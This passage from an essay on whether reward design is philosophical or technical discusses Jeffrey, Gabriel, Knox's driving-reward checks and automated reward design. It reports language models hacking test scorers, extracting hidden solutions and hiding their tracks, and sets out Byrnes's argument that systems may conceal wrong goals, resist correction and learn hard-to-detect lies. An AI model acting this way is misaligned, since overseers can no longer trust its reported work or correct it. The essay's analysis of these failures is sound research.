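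The same reasoning applies when an engineer tests a trained robot. If it makes 1,000 simulated trips without falling, the engineer can rule out, at the 5 per cent significance level, a rate of falling higher than about one trip in 330. At the stricter 1 per cent level, the engineer can rule out only rates higher than about one in 217. Before the engineer can accept that the robot walks safely, someone has to choose the significance level and the acceptable rate of falling. Choices that suit a warehouse, where a fall dents a crate, are probably wrong for a hospital ward, where a fall could break a patient's hip.

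Rudner's critics thought he had misdescribed the scientist's job. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argues that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave it to others to act on them. His example is the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. Nothing in the hypothesis determines whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys. How bad it would be to accept the hypothesis wrongly depends on which, so a probability high enough for the monkeys could be too low for the children. The problem is worse for a law of nature, which people will use in decisions that nobody can list in advance.

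Jeffrey separates a rational decision into two parts, how likely each outcome is and how good or bad it would be, and illustrates this with the ice on a lake. Suppose someone thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break. If skating is as good as getting wet is bad, the sum is 4 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 3, which is above zero, so skating is the better choice. If the evidence about the ice stays the same but getting wet is five times as bad as skating is good, the sum is 4 × 1 − 1 × 5 = −1, and staying on the shore is better.

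Rudner anticipated a reply like this. He argued that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has probability p has accepted another hypothesis, that its probability is p, and so still has to make a value judgement. This doesn't seem to follow, because someone can be 80 per cent confident in the ice without accepting a second claim about that confidence, just as someone can be cold without accepting a theory of temperature.

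Isaac Levi separated accepting a hypothesis from acting on it, and Audi uses this distinction to assess Rudner's argument. *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, a chapter of a book on scientific reasoning, argues that Rudner used the word "scientist" in two senses. In the narrow sense, a scientist investigates nature and reports where the evidence points. In the broad sense, a scientist also writes drug manuals and advises governments, and has to make ethical judgements in doing so, as any member of society would. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts the criticism of Rudner's original argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

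As an account of pure research, Jeffrey's view is at least as plausible as Rudner's, but it does not keep values out of reward design. Jeffrey's skater needs a probability that the ice will hold and a value for each outcome, and Jeffrey declines to discuss how anyone could justify the values. A reward function supplies values of that kind. An engineer who follows Jeffrey could tell a hospital that one version of the robot falls once in 330 trips, while another falls once in 900 but takes twice as long. The hospital would then make the value judgement, deciding whether fewer falls justify the extra time, and the engineer would write that judgement into the function.

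Two papers on machine-learning benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing systems, find similar judgements in testing. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a challenge in which researchers used models to predict how people's lives would turn out, mostly with poor results. If researchers wrongly conclude that such outcomes are hard to predict, governments may miss chances to help people, and if researchers wrongly conclude the opposite, governments may waste public money on programs that don't work. The paper holds that weighing these errors requires value judgements. *Making Intelligence* (2022) argues that ethical values also enter when researchers select a benchmark's tasks and choose the standards for calling it valid. An engineer who adjusts a reward until the robot passes a test takes on whatever values went into that test, though neither paper is about reward functions.

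### What a "correct" reward function would be

In the earlier example of the artificial leg, the user and the therapist could agree on all the medical facts and still disagree about whether a symmetric gait is better than an uneven one. One of them may be mistaken, or there may be no correct answer. Metaethics is the branch of philosophy concerned with what moral judgements are and whether any of them is true, and its main positions differ on whether someone in such a disagreement must be mistaken.

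A moral realist holds that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If so, there is a correct ranking of the two gaits (possibly a tie), and a correct reward function is one that produces it. If the user and the therapist rank the gaits differently, at least one of them is wrong. People can disagree about a moral fact, as mathematicians can disagree about an unproved conjecture. Realism would mean that the designer has to discover the correct ranking, but it doesn't provide a way to do so.

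Naturalists, who are one kind of realist, pose a serious challenge to the argument. They say that goodness is an ordinary property of the world, perhaps people's wellbeing over their whole lives. If so, the facts about the leg and its user would determine the ranking after all, and a perfect learner could work it out. But the designer would first need to know that goodness is lifetime wellbeing rather than, say, getting what one wants, and more measurements of wellbeing wouldn't establish that. The naturalist can reply that people can find out what goodness is by investigating it, as scientists did with water. If that is right, moral inquiry is closer to science than the argument assumes, though a better training method still wouldn't carry it out on its own.

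Could a sufficiently intelligent learner discover the moral facts for itself? Petersen connects this question with an old dispute between rationalists, who think that pure intellect can lead to ethical goals, and sentimentalists, who think that reason has no bearing on fundamental values. He describes a difficulty with the idea that a system could learn its final goals. Learning means adjusting something in response to errors, and errors are always relative to some standard. If a system adjusts a goal by a further standard, that standard was its real final goal all along. The chess program AlphaZero, for example, learned to value its queen only because a queen helps to win games, and it would sacrifice the queen to win. Nothing in its training could change its goal of winning. Petersen proposes to avoid the difficulty by blending a complex final value from simpler ones. For ordinary reward-trained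 systems, though, the designer provides the standard, even if moral facts exist.

Constructivists agree that some moral judgements are correct, but hold that they are correct because a suitable procedure would produce them. One such procedure is people reasoning under fair conditions to reach agreement. A correct reward function is then one that the procedure would produce, and it makes no sense to ask which function is right until the procedure is settled. The designer has to ask who takes part and on what terms. For example, it isn't obvious that the therapist should have an equal say over someone else's leg. Gabriel's preference for fair principles over "true" ones has something in common with this view.

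For a relativist, a moral judgement is correct only by some standard, such as that of a person or a culture. One reward function could be correct by the user's standard and another by the therapist's, and the designer could learn a good deal about both standards by asking questions. If the leg has one wearer, this may be enough. But a robot that walks through a hospital meets patients, nurses and visitors with different standards, and it can walk past them in only one way at a time. Relativism gives the designer no neutral standard for choosing among theirs.

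Expressivists think that when people call something good, they are expressing approval or a plan to act in a certain way, rather than describing it. If they are right, there is no moral fact for a reward function to match, and the user and the therapist disagree roughly as a couple planning a holiday together disagree about where to go. An expressivist can still criticise a reward function for resting on a false belief about knees, or for weighing the same pain differently on Mondays and Tuesdays for no reason. Many expressivists also call some moral judgements true, meaning roughly that they endorse them.

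*Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* assumes that two people can hold contradictory values without either being wrong. Many realists would reject that, but the argument about reward design requires only that informed people can differ and that someone has to choose. Both claims are compatible with all of these positions. Even a sceptic who thinks that every moral claim is false has to choose a weight for symmetry, since leaving it out sets the weight to zero.

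### Whether every value judgement is philosophical

The argument is weaker when people use it to claim, as they usually do, that whatever technical means can't settle is philosophy. If a value judgement fixes the ranking and technical means can't supply one, it follows only that technical means alone don't solve the whole problem. Unlimited data wouldn't determine whether green is a nicer colour for a robot than grey, but choosing the colour doesn't require a philosopher. An engineer who designs a bridge uses a safety margin that reflects a judgement about acceptable risk, and usually gets it from a building code. Much of what is left over in reward design is also taste, commercial judgement or politics.

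A choice becomes philosophical when people want reasons for it and disagree about those reasons. If a patient asks why the robot hurried past her to save a doctor ten seconds, a good answer would explain why the doctor's time counts for more than her peace of mind, and perhaps whether it still would with fifty patients in the corridor. Telling her "we set that weight to 2" doesn't explain this. The designer may never have thought about it, but the reward function already gives the robot a policy for that corridor, and the patient could fairly ask someone to defend it.

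So the argument most firmly supports a modest conclusion, that reward design is philosophical to a degree that depends on the task. Every reward function involves value judgements, but some are trivial or already settled, and an engineer can look them up. The philosophical part consists of the judgements that people who know the facts still dispute, and the unclear concepts that designers need in order to state them. This part is close to nothing for Go and considerable for a device that trades a person's pain against their future health.

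### Whether values can wait until the engineering is done

Someone who accepts all this might still want to do the engineering first and leave the philosophy until later. Gabriel calls this view the "simple thesis". It holds that engineers can solve the technical problem of making a system follow values, and that people can then give it whatever values they like. If that is true, the philosophical questions are real, but engineers needn't wait for philosophers to agree on the answers.

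Gabriel doubts it because the training method may affect which values the system can take on. Act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one producing the greatest happiness overall, has the same maximising structure as reinforcement learning, so it should be comparatively easy to build into a learning system. Other moral theories fit less well. On some views, people only need enough of certain goods, not as much as possible. On others, individuals have rights that limit what anyone may do to them, whatever the total benefit. Under Kantian theories, an agent must test its reasons before acting, which requires it to understand what a reason is.

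Gabriel mentions technical work that might help. "Quantilizers" are designed to be indifferent among a top tier of good outcomes instead of pursuing the very best one. Engineers can also train a system to maximise its reward within fixed limits, but Gabriel notes that the most promising version requires the designer to specify the limits fully in advance and tends to satisfy them only approximately. In a later example, Mestres and colleagues set limits on their humanoid robot's posture and accepted a one-in-ten chance of breaking them. That may be good enough for keeping a robot's hips up, but few people would call something a right if others were allowed to violate it one time in ten.

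Gabriel claims only that the methods may influence which values people can encode, and that it may be difficult to guarantee respect for rights. He gives reasons to expect a poor fit, but no experiment in which engineers tried and failed to build a theory of rights into a system. He also keeps part of the simple thesis, agreeing that AI should be compatible with a wide range of values, and adds that engineers may have to aim for this deliberately.

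The best defence of loading values later is that engineers can already do it on a small scale. Roy trained a program to generate molecules that might be useful as drugs. The program scored each molecule on how much it resembled known drugs and how strongly it was likely to bind to a target protein. Roy made the trade-off between the two scores an input to the program, so that a chemist could choose it after training. He describes this as effectively postponing the problem of reward specification until the system is in use. The arrangement is also ethically appealing, because the person who chooses the trade-off knows more about the situation than the designer did months before, and may have to live with the result.

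Bostrom suggested a bolder version, which Petersen discusses. A designer gives a machine the fixed aim of realising the values that someone has described in a sealed envelope. The machine can't read the description, so it has to infer the values from what it learns about the writer. Petersen thinks it would have little incentive to harm people in the meantime, since the writer probably wouldn't want that. The engineering could then be finished before anyone had settled the ethics, although someone would still have to write the description.

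Roy's results also show how much can depend on the method of loading. In the more usual approach, the user gives each objective a weight and the program maximises the weighted sum. Suppose that molecule A scores 1 and 0 on the two objectives, molecule B scores 0 and 1, and molecule C scores 0.4 on both. If the weights add up to 1, C's weighted sum is always 0.4, while either A's or B's is at least 0.5, so a user who wants an even compromise can't get C by changing the weights.

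Roy tested this by ruling out parts of the range of possible scores, which made such balanced molecules harder to reach. The program that used weights then favoured the extremes. His method lets the user directly request a region of trade-offs. With the full range allowed, the correlation between the requested and actual trade-offs was 0.97 with his method and 0.91 with weights. With four objectives instead of two, the figures were 0.89 and 0.61.

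Gabriel is right that a method can shut out some values without anyone intending it, since users of the first program couldn't reliably ask for balance. But engineers can sometimes fix this, as the defender says, and Roy did so without settling any question of ethics. Still, asking for a balance between two scores is much easier than asking a system to respect someone's rights, so success with molecules is weak evidence about whether engineers can make the harder request possible.

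Reward design isn't purely technical even if the choice is postponed, because someone still has to make it later. Some choices also can't be postponed. Before training, Roy had to decide which qualities of a molecule to score and how to score them. His largest tests scored binding, resemblance to known drugs, ease of manufacture and weight, with a penalty for heavy molecules, so a chemist who also cares about how the drug affects fish in rivers has no setting to adjust for that.

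## How much of the problem engineering can solve

In some of the best-known failures of reward design, the designers knew what they wanted and any onlooker would have agreed with them, but the system learned something else. The engineering view is strongest in these cases, because a better method can fix the mistake without anyone having to decide what is good.

### Reward hacking in a boat race and in programming tests

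The standard example is the boat Gabriel mentions, which circled for points. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions*, most people take the goal of CoastRunners to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress round the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race, so they trained a program on the score. The program found an isolated lagoon where it could collect points without completing the course. DeepMind (2020) classes this as a failure of shaping, since the targets worked as hints about the route but changed which policy was best.

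Language models now exploit scoring rules in programming tests. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, describes its tests of o3, an OpenAI model. On one task from a collection called RE-Bench, o3 eventually hacked the scoring in every run. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on another collection, HCAST. The model could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench tasks, which made the function easier to bypass and may have suggested the idea. METR adds that the RE-Bench tasks may also be harder and that the software around the model differed, so the visible scoring may not explain the whole gap. The score wasn't strictly a reward, because these were tests rather than training, but the model exploited it in the same way.

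Clearer instructions don't always stop a model from hacking its scoring. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes a one-week project by a participant in a safety course. In that project, o3 hacked the scoring in 10 out of 10 runs, according to another language model that judged them. Clearer instructions made no difference, but an instruction that said more about the situation cut the number to 3 out of 10. Although ten runs is a small sample, a drop that large would rarely happen by chance.

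A year later the problem was bad enough to spoil METR's estimate of the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. To estimate it, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done.

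Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts runs in which the model cheats as failures, which puts GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raises it to more than 270 hours, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) describes as beyond the range where METR trusts its test. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, though the result is unfavourable to the company.

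Presumably nobody at OpenAI or METR thinks that extracting a hidden answer is a good way to write software. METR had to define "cheating" for its tasks, and people could argue about borderline cases, such as a clever shortcut that the testers hadn't foreseen. But most of the work is the technical task of building a scorer that only honest work can satisfy, or a model that works honestly even when the scorer can be fooled.

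### A guarantee for shaping

Shaping gives a learning system hints, which are often useful, and engineers can do better than patch the problems it causes. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes OpenAI's program for the team game Dota, which learned from a weighted mixture of signals chosen by people who knew the game well. When the researchers rewarded it only for winning and penalised it only for losing, it learned about ten times more slowly.

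The 1999 theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell, mentioned earlier, shows how to add hints without changing which policies are best. Engineers call the score that the designer gives each situation its potential, and write it as Φ (phi). When the system moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

instead of the original reward r alone. The guarantee holds whatever numbers the designer chooses for Φ.

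This is because the hints cancel. The system gains a situation's potential on arriving and loses it on leaving, and the factor γ makes the two amounts match after discounting. Over a run of T steps, the hints add up to γᵀΦ(last situation) − Φ(first situation). If the potential is 0 wherever a run can end, only −Φ(first situation) remains, which the system's actions can't change.

In one example, a corridor's exit is two steps from the start and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The designer sets the potential to minus the number of steps left, so it is −2 at the start, −1 in the middle and 0 at the exit. One system walks straight out, while another turns back once on the way.

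| Route | Hints after discounting | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Start, middle, exit | 1.1 + 0.9 | 2 |
| Start, middle, start, middle, exit | 1.1 − 0.72 + 0.891 + 0.729 | 2 |

Both systems collect 2 points of hints, so turning back gains nothing. The hints still help because the first step in the right direction earns 1.1 points immediately, so the system can start learning before it happens to find the exit.

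Knox warns that people often overlook the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes that the learner keeps a separate estimate for every situation, which a large neural network doesn't do, and that the task is "proper", meaning roughly that it is sure to end. How a run ends also matters. If a robot can also end its run by falling down a hole in the middle of the corridor, and the designer leaves the potential there at −1, the sum is no longer 2 for every route.

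The theorem also takes r as given, so if r ranks a crash above staying parked, the shaped reward does too. An engineer could have made finishing the race the base reward and used position on the course as the potential. That would have given the boat plenty of hints without making it worthwhile to circle, but the engineer would still have had to decide, without help from the theorem, that finishing was the goal.

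### Eight checks on driving rewards

Some tests can find faults in the reward function r itself. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) propose eight in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* and apply them to the 19 self-driving papers mentioned earlier. They examined 10 of the papers closely and wrote to the researchers to fill in missing details. A reward function that fails any of the first five tests has a fault, while failing one of the last three is only a warning.

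| Check | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Hints that may change the best policy | 13 of 19 papers used shaping, and none of the 8 examined closely discussed whether it was safe |
| Order of outcomes | A worse outcome ranked above a better one | 7 of 9 ranked a crash halfway above staying parked |
| Risk | More tolerance of crashes than people have | 9 of 9 allowed driving no safer than a drunk teenager's |
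| Loopholes | Unwanted behaviour that the reward encourages | No blatant case, but one car stuck to the centre of a track where other lines were better |
| Missing terms | Outcomes that matter but earn nothing | 10 of 10 lacked at least one |
| Redundant terms | The same outcome counted twice | No count given |
| Trial and error | Weights adjusted until the behaviour looked right | 8 of 8 |
| Incomplete description | Details left out of the paper | 9 of 10 |

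The result for risk is the most alarming. Even under the most cautious of the nine functions, a driver who crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States would be acceptable. The researchers roughly estimated the teenager's crash rate by multiplying the rate for sober drivers of that age by 37, but an error of a few hundred per cent would hardly matter when the gap is a factor of 2,000. One of the nine functions was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The researchers also calculated returns without discounting, although nearly all the papers discounted them.

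These failures support the engineering view. The researchers who wrote the functions surely didn't want cars to crash, and they could have found the problem by adding up the rewards for two imaginary drives. Knox and colleagues object to the term "reward hacking" because it implies that the system is at fault, when it is correctly maximising a faulty function.

The difficulty of learning can be a technical reason to start with a small crash penalty, but it doesn't justify permanently keeping one that is too small. A system new to driving crashes so often that a heavy penalty could teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that the penalty can start small and grow to its proper size as the driving improves, or that training can start from a policy that already drives fairly well.

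The check for missing terms is less purely technical. There is no agreed list of what a driving reward should include, so Knox and colleagues assume one that covers progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear, passengers' experience and effects on the world outside the car. They judge that all ten functions left something out. A designer who thought the reward for a private car needn't account for the climate would use a shorter list, and the check couldn't show that this designer was wrong.

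Knox and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They name passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and nearby residents, among others, as having an interest in how a car drives, but they had found no research on how to measure how well a reward function serves these people. When they check whether a reward function ranks outcomes as people do, they require a match only where people agree.

### What the crash lottery can and cannot reveal

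The check on risk uses a gamble like the one in the first section, where a successful trip scores 10, a crash −50 and staying parked 0. If the chance of a crash is q, setting off has an expected return of

10(1 − q) − 50q = 10 − 60q.

As before, this is 4 at q = 0.1 and 0 at q = 1/6, so the system drives whenever the risk of a crash is below one in six. In Knox's example, the person whose wishes count would rather leave the car parked than take a one-in-ten risk, so the function is misaligned even though it ranks the three outcomes correctly.

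Knox and colleagues convert such thresholds into kilometres per crash, which are easier to judge. Suppose each trip is 10 km. At the threshold, the car completes five trips out of six and crashes halfway through the other, so it covers 55 km per crash, a rate few people would accept as passengers.

The calculation also works in reverse. If the car should set off only when fewer than one trip in 100,000 would end in a crash, the penalty has to be about 1,000,000 instead of 50. The engineer then has to check that training preserves this penalty, because some learning programs cut every reward to a range such as −1 to 1. With a crash at −1 and an arrival at 1, the system would accept any risk below one in two. Discounting can also weaken the penalty. Knox calculates that for a car that makes ten decisions a second with γ = 0.99, a reward 46 seconds away counts for 1 per cent of its value.

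All of this is useful and requires no moral philosophy. But the equation only shows which risk a set of numbers implies, not that one crash in 100,000 trips is acceptable and one in 50,000 isn't. Knox and colleagues take the crash rates of 16-year-olds and drunk drivers as very rough bounds on what American society tolerates, because American law lets 16-year-olds drive and forbids drunk driving. Someone could accept this as evidence of what a country permits human drivers to do and still think that a company with 10,000 driverless cars should meet a higher standard than a teenager who is learning.

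The value for staying parked matters as well. Zero seems natural when the passenger is going shopping. If the passenger is having a heart attack and no ambulance is coming, staying parked might deserve −40, and the car would then set off whenever the risk of a crash was below five in six. The passenger might well accept that risk, but a pedestrian on the route, who gains nothing from the trip, might not. The reward function gives a crash the same −50 whichever of them gets hurt.

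### Why experts get the numbers wrong

Most designers work by trial and error rather than by calculations like these. They write a reward function, train a system, watch what it does and adjust the weights until they like the result. In a survey by Knox and his colleagues, 92 per cent of 24 reinforcement-learning experts had designed their latest reward function this way.

Booth, Knox and colleagues studied the practice in *The perils of trial-and-error reward design* (2023), using Hungry Thirsty, a small simulated world where an agent has to find food and water. They compared many reward functions under different learning conditions, and in every experiment the best function changed with the conditions. They also ranked all the functions under each set of conditions and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Agreement was always below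 0.2 and often below 0.1.

They also asked experts to write reward functions for this world. Knox reports that 68 per cent of the experts overfitted, tuning their functions to the conditions they were testing and making them worse for other conditions. With DDQN, a common learning method, one participant's first function led to a mean score of 138,092, while the function they finally chose led to a score of 1,031.

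A different learning method can't be the whole explanation, because many of the reward functions described the wrong task. Food and water were 5 steps apart in an easy version of the world and 15 in a hard version. For 53 per cent of the experts, even the best possible policy under their function did badly in the hard version.

Knox attributes much of this to the way 83 per cent of the experts used rewards, which was to rank situations by how desirable they were without working out what the rewards would add up to. One expert gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The order seems sensible, but the totals can favour going without food. Suppose an agent is satisfied for 5 steps of every round trip between food and water and thirsty for the rest. In the easy version, a round trip takes 10 steps and earns 5 −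 1.75 = 3.25, slightly more than the 3 points for staying by the water and going hungry. In the hard version, the trip takes 30 steps and earns 5 − 8.75 = −3.75, while staying by the water for the same time earns 9.

This may be the best evidence for the engineering view. The experts did not need to argue about what was good for the agent, and many still wrote reward functions that failed to express the task. It also weakens the philosophical reading that published weights show how much people value each goal. If a designer doubled the weight on smoothness because that got one learning method to work, the new weight is weak evidence of how much anyone values smoothness.

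Knox's remedy is to keep the description of the task separate from the hints. The designer should find the simplest outcomes that distinguish success from failure, combine them with weights, and adjust the weights until the function ranks outcomes and gambles as the designer would. Knox calls this only a sketch and says the field has no best practices yet. The method is a way for designers to write down their own ranking accurately, but it doesn't establish whether a hospital's patients would share that ranking.

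### Programs that write reward functions

A program might design rewards better than people do. Eureka, a system from 2023, uses a language model for this. According to *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), the model reads a description of the task and writes several reward functions as code. Eureka trains an agent on each, keeps the best and gives the model numerical results, such as how much each reward term contributed. The model then writes improved versions, and the cycle repeats.

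Eureka's weakness is that it never shows the language model what the agent does. Lee and colleagues asked for a simulated humanoid to walk up to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. Under Eureka's reward function, the humanoid threw the package to the target instead, and the numbers still looked good because the package had arrived.

Their Reward Design Agent adds a model that can watch video. It works as follows.

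1. The model, GPT-5, reads the instruction and splits it into smaller tasks, such as walking to the package and making contact with it.
2. It writes four or eight reward functions, each a weighted sum with a term for every smaller task.
3. The system trains an agent on each function and records several attempts on video.
4. The model watches the videos, scores each smaller task from 0 to 1 and explains the score in words.
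5. The system keeps the reward function with the highest average. The model rewrites any vague tasks and revises the code to fix the faults it saw.

Steps 3 to 5 run five times. In one round, the humanoid leaned its body against the box and shoved it. The model detected that the hands were barely touching the box and changed the code to make the reward for moving the box proportional to the weaker of the two hands' contact, so the reward was zero if either hand was off the box.

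Lee and colleagues tested the method on 12 tabletop tasks for robot arms, such as inserting a plug, and on 4 tasks for a humanoid. They measured success with each benchmark's own test, such as whether the object reached its target. To measure alignment with the instruction, they had another model, GPT-4.1, rate five videos of each trained agent. It rated each video four times on a five-point scale, and they rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1.

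| Who wrote the reward | Tabletop alignment | Tabletop success | Humanoid alignment | Humanoid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

On the package task, the humanoid's alignment score was only 0.30 even though it was already getting the box to the target every time. Further rounds raised the score to 0.68. Most of the improvement came from watching the videos. In a test on two tasks, adding this step to an improved version of Eureka raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82.

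The comparison with people is less fair than it looks. The human-written reward functions came with the benchmarks, but the humanoid benchmark had no written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote some. GPT-4.1 therefore judged the human designers' work against instructions those designers had never seen. This doesn't explain the success rate of 0.08, which came from the benchmark's own test.

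The method also takes a lot of computation because every candidate function needs its own training run, so five rounds of eight candidates require 40 runs. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball kept the humanoid from learning to throw it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method succeeds less often than Eureka on some tasks, and regard closer alignment with the instruction as their main contribution.

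### Whether automation solves the value question or moves it

Lee and colleagues define their problem precisely enough to show where the value judgements are. They look for the reward function R that maximises

S(L(E, R), I).

Here E is the environment, L is the learning algorithm that turns a reward function into a trained policy, I is the instruction, and S is a score for how well the policy's behaviour fits the instruction. The method searches for the reward function R and takes E, L, I and S as given.

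Whoever writes I and chooses S therefore decides what counts as good behaviour. Throwing the package passed the benchmark's own test, but it became a failure when Lee and colleagues wrote an instruction that asked for contact and pushing. They had good reason to, since a package might contain glass. But if it contained pillows, and a person were waiting for the robot to clear the corridor, throwing might be the better policy. The search could not reveal this because it began after someone had written the instruction.

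The instruction doesn't fully specify how to push either. In the version that Lee and colleagues print for this task, the humanoid has to maintain contact with the package and push it, but hands aren't mentioned. GPT-5 added the hands when it split the instruction into smaller tasks, and then marked the humanoid down for using its body. The code therefore enforced an assumption that wasn't in the instruction. Most people would probably picture hands too, although someone moving a heavy wardrobe might well use a shoulder.

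An engineer could reply that moving the question is an achievement. Hardly anyone can tell from a page of weights how a robot will behave, but a warehouse manager, a nurse or a judge can read "maintain contact and push" and object to it. The engineer can then build whatever the instruction requires, much as Jeffrey wanted scientists to supply probabilities and leave the decision to others. This reply seems right for many tasks, and putting the instruction in words makes the value judgement easier to find and change.

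Automating reward design still leaves open what counts as good behaviour. Suppose a hospital tells the system to "move quickly without upsetting patients". The system could write dozens of reward functions and process hours of video, but GPT-5 would still have to set a threshold for how upset a patient may be before the robot slows down, and GPT-4.1 would still need a standard for rating the result a 3 or a 4. If the hospital never specifies these, the two models' defaults will determine them. An engineer could measure how often the models agree with each other or with the nurses, but would still have to decide whose ratings to use as the standard.

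### Byrnes on what remains unsolved when the goal is clear

So far the engineering view has rested on successes. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future learning systems, thinks that the technical problem is real, separate from questions of value and far from solved. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he asks what code people should write if they want a very capable system to pursue some goal X. He allows that people's intentions can be confused or contradictory, but sets such cases aside. Everyone agrees that a system shouldn't wait for a good moment to murder its programmers, and he argues that nobody knows how to guarantee even that.

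David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, suggest that a neural network could choose the reward to suit each user. For a user who wants to get fit, the reward might be based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and the network would adjust it according to how satisfied the user said they were. Byrnes replies that a capable system could raise the step count by fixing the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise endlessly.

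An engineer would fix the paint shaker the way OpenAI could have fixed the boat, by watching what happens and changing the reward. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop" and thinks it works well today, but he expects it to fail once systems can plan well enough to foresee the engineer's correction. A system pursuing the wrong goal would then treat the correction as an obstacle, and might hide what it was doing until nobody could switch it off.

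*We need a field of Reward Function Design*, a shorter piece by Byrnes, gives a reason to expect concealment. A designer might want to penalise lying, but can only penalise the lies that someone detects. Suppose every lie earns 5 points and each detected lie also loses 10. If people detect one lie in five, lying earns 5 − 2 = 3 points on average, so training makes it more common. At that rate of detection, a penalty of 100 would make lying lose points on average, but the kind of lie that people catch only one time in 50 would still earn an average of 3, so training would favour lies that are hard to detect.

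Even a perfect reward function might not be enough, because a system can learn goals that differ from what earned it reward. Byrnes compares this with people who avoid an addictive drug. Their brains' reward systems would respond strongly to the drug, but they have learned to value other things and never take it. Avoiding the drug is good for them, but a programmer who used the reward to predict their behaviour would get it wrong.

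Byrnes bases his prediction on how such systems would work. They don't exist yet, and no experiment has tested the prediction. He thinks people can mostly take the apparent kindness of today's chatbots at face value, because those chatbots learned mainly from human writing, whereas the systems he worries about would learn mainly from reward. But he adds that bad behaviour is growing from a low level as developers train language models more with rewards. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to cover its tracks are consistent with this, but METR detected them, so the debugging loop was still working at least in part.

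If Byrnes is right, the engineering view is correct about where much of the difficulty lies but too optimistic about how much engineers can solve. He complains that textbooks spend a few paragraphs on choosing a reward function and hundreds of pages on maximising it. Knox and colleagues make the same complaint about Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, where they counted four paragraphs on designing a reward without a known measure of performance. Byrnes wants a research field devoted to reward design, but accepts that it might find that no reward function makes such a system care about people.

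### The case for giving up hand design

Mathewson, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wants people to stop writing reward functions by hand altogether. He appeals to Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that building human ideas about thinking into AI systems doesn't work in the long run. He argues that researchers have applied this lesson to how systems learn, but not to what they learn from. Hand-written rewards suit games, where people have also written the world the system acts in. A system that meets new tasks every day in the real world can't wait for an expert to write a reward function for each one.

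Even the successes among his examples needed a lot of human work. The usual rule sets for Go disagree in rare cases about who has won, and AlphaGo's developers had to adopt one that a computer could apply. Sony's program for the racing game Gran Turismo at first learned to follow a fast opponent, because it earned points for progress and overtaking risked a collision. Its designers then added a reward for passing. They also wanted it to obey the sport's rules of fair conduct, which they described as important but under-specified, so they had to decide how hard a driver could race without being unfair.

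Mathewson considers several alternatives to designing rewards by hand, including rewards that evolve, agents that reward one another and reward models that learn from people's judgements. He thinks evolution could work but might take a very long time, and people would still have to decide whether the resulting behaviour was intelligent or worth having. So although he wants people to stop writing reward functions, he expects rewards to keep coming from people, mostly through large collections of their preferences.

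This makes his position less radical than it first appears. He wants to change how people express what they want, but not where the standard comes from. He also asks who is behind a reward function and who has to live with the result, especially when these are different groups. A delivery company could train its robots on a million customer ratings without writing any reward code, and none of those ratings might come from people who use wheelchairs on the same pavements.

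## Can a single number express what is good?

Mathewson wants rewards to come from people's judgements, and Lee and colleagues let a language model write the reward code, but both still use a single number to measure how well a system is doing. Richard Sutton turned this practice into a general claim, the "reward hypothesis", that people can describe any goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of one number that a system receives over time. The hypothesis is about goals, so it differs from the proposal that maximising a reward would be enough to produce intelligence.

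If Sutton is right, a designer who can't find a suitable reward function should keep looking. If he is wrong, some goals have no reward function, and more data or computing power won't produce one.

### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, neither confirm nor refute the hypothesis. They work out which preferences it holds for.

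They start from histories, where a history is everything a system observes and does, in order. One of their examples is a driverless taxi that runs between an airport and a university and should balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Its designer will prefer some trips to others. Because traffic is unpredictable, the designer also needs preferences between gambles, where a single gamble might be a 90 per cent chance of one trip and a 10 per cent chance of another. The five conditions are as follows.

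1. Completeness: given any two gambles, the designer prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
3. Independence: a designer who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same coin toss between B and C, whatever C is and however the coin is weighted.
4. Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
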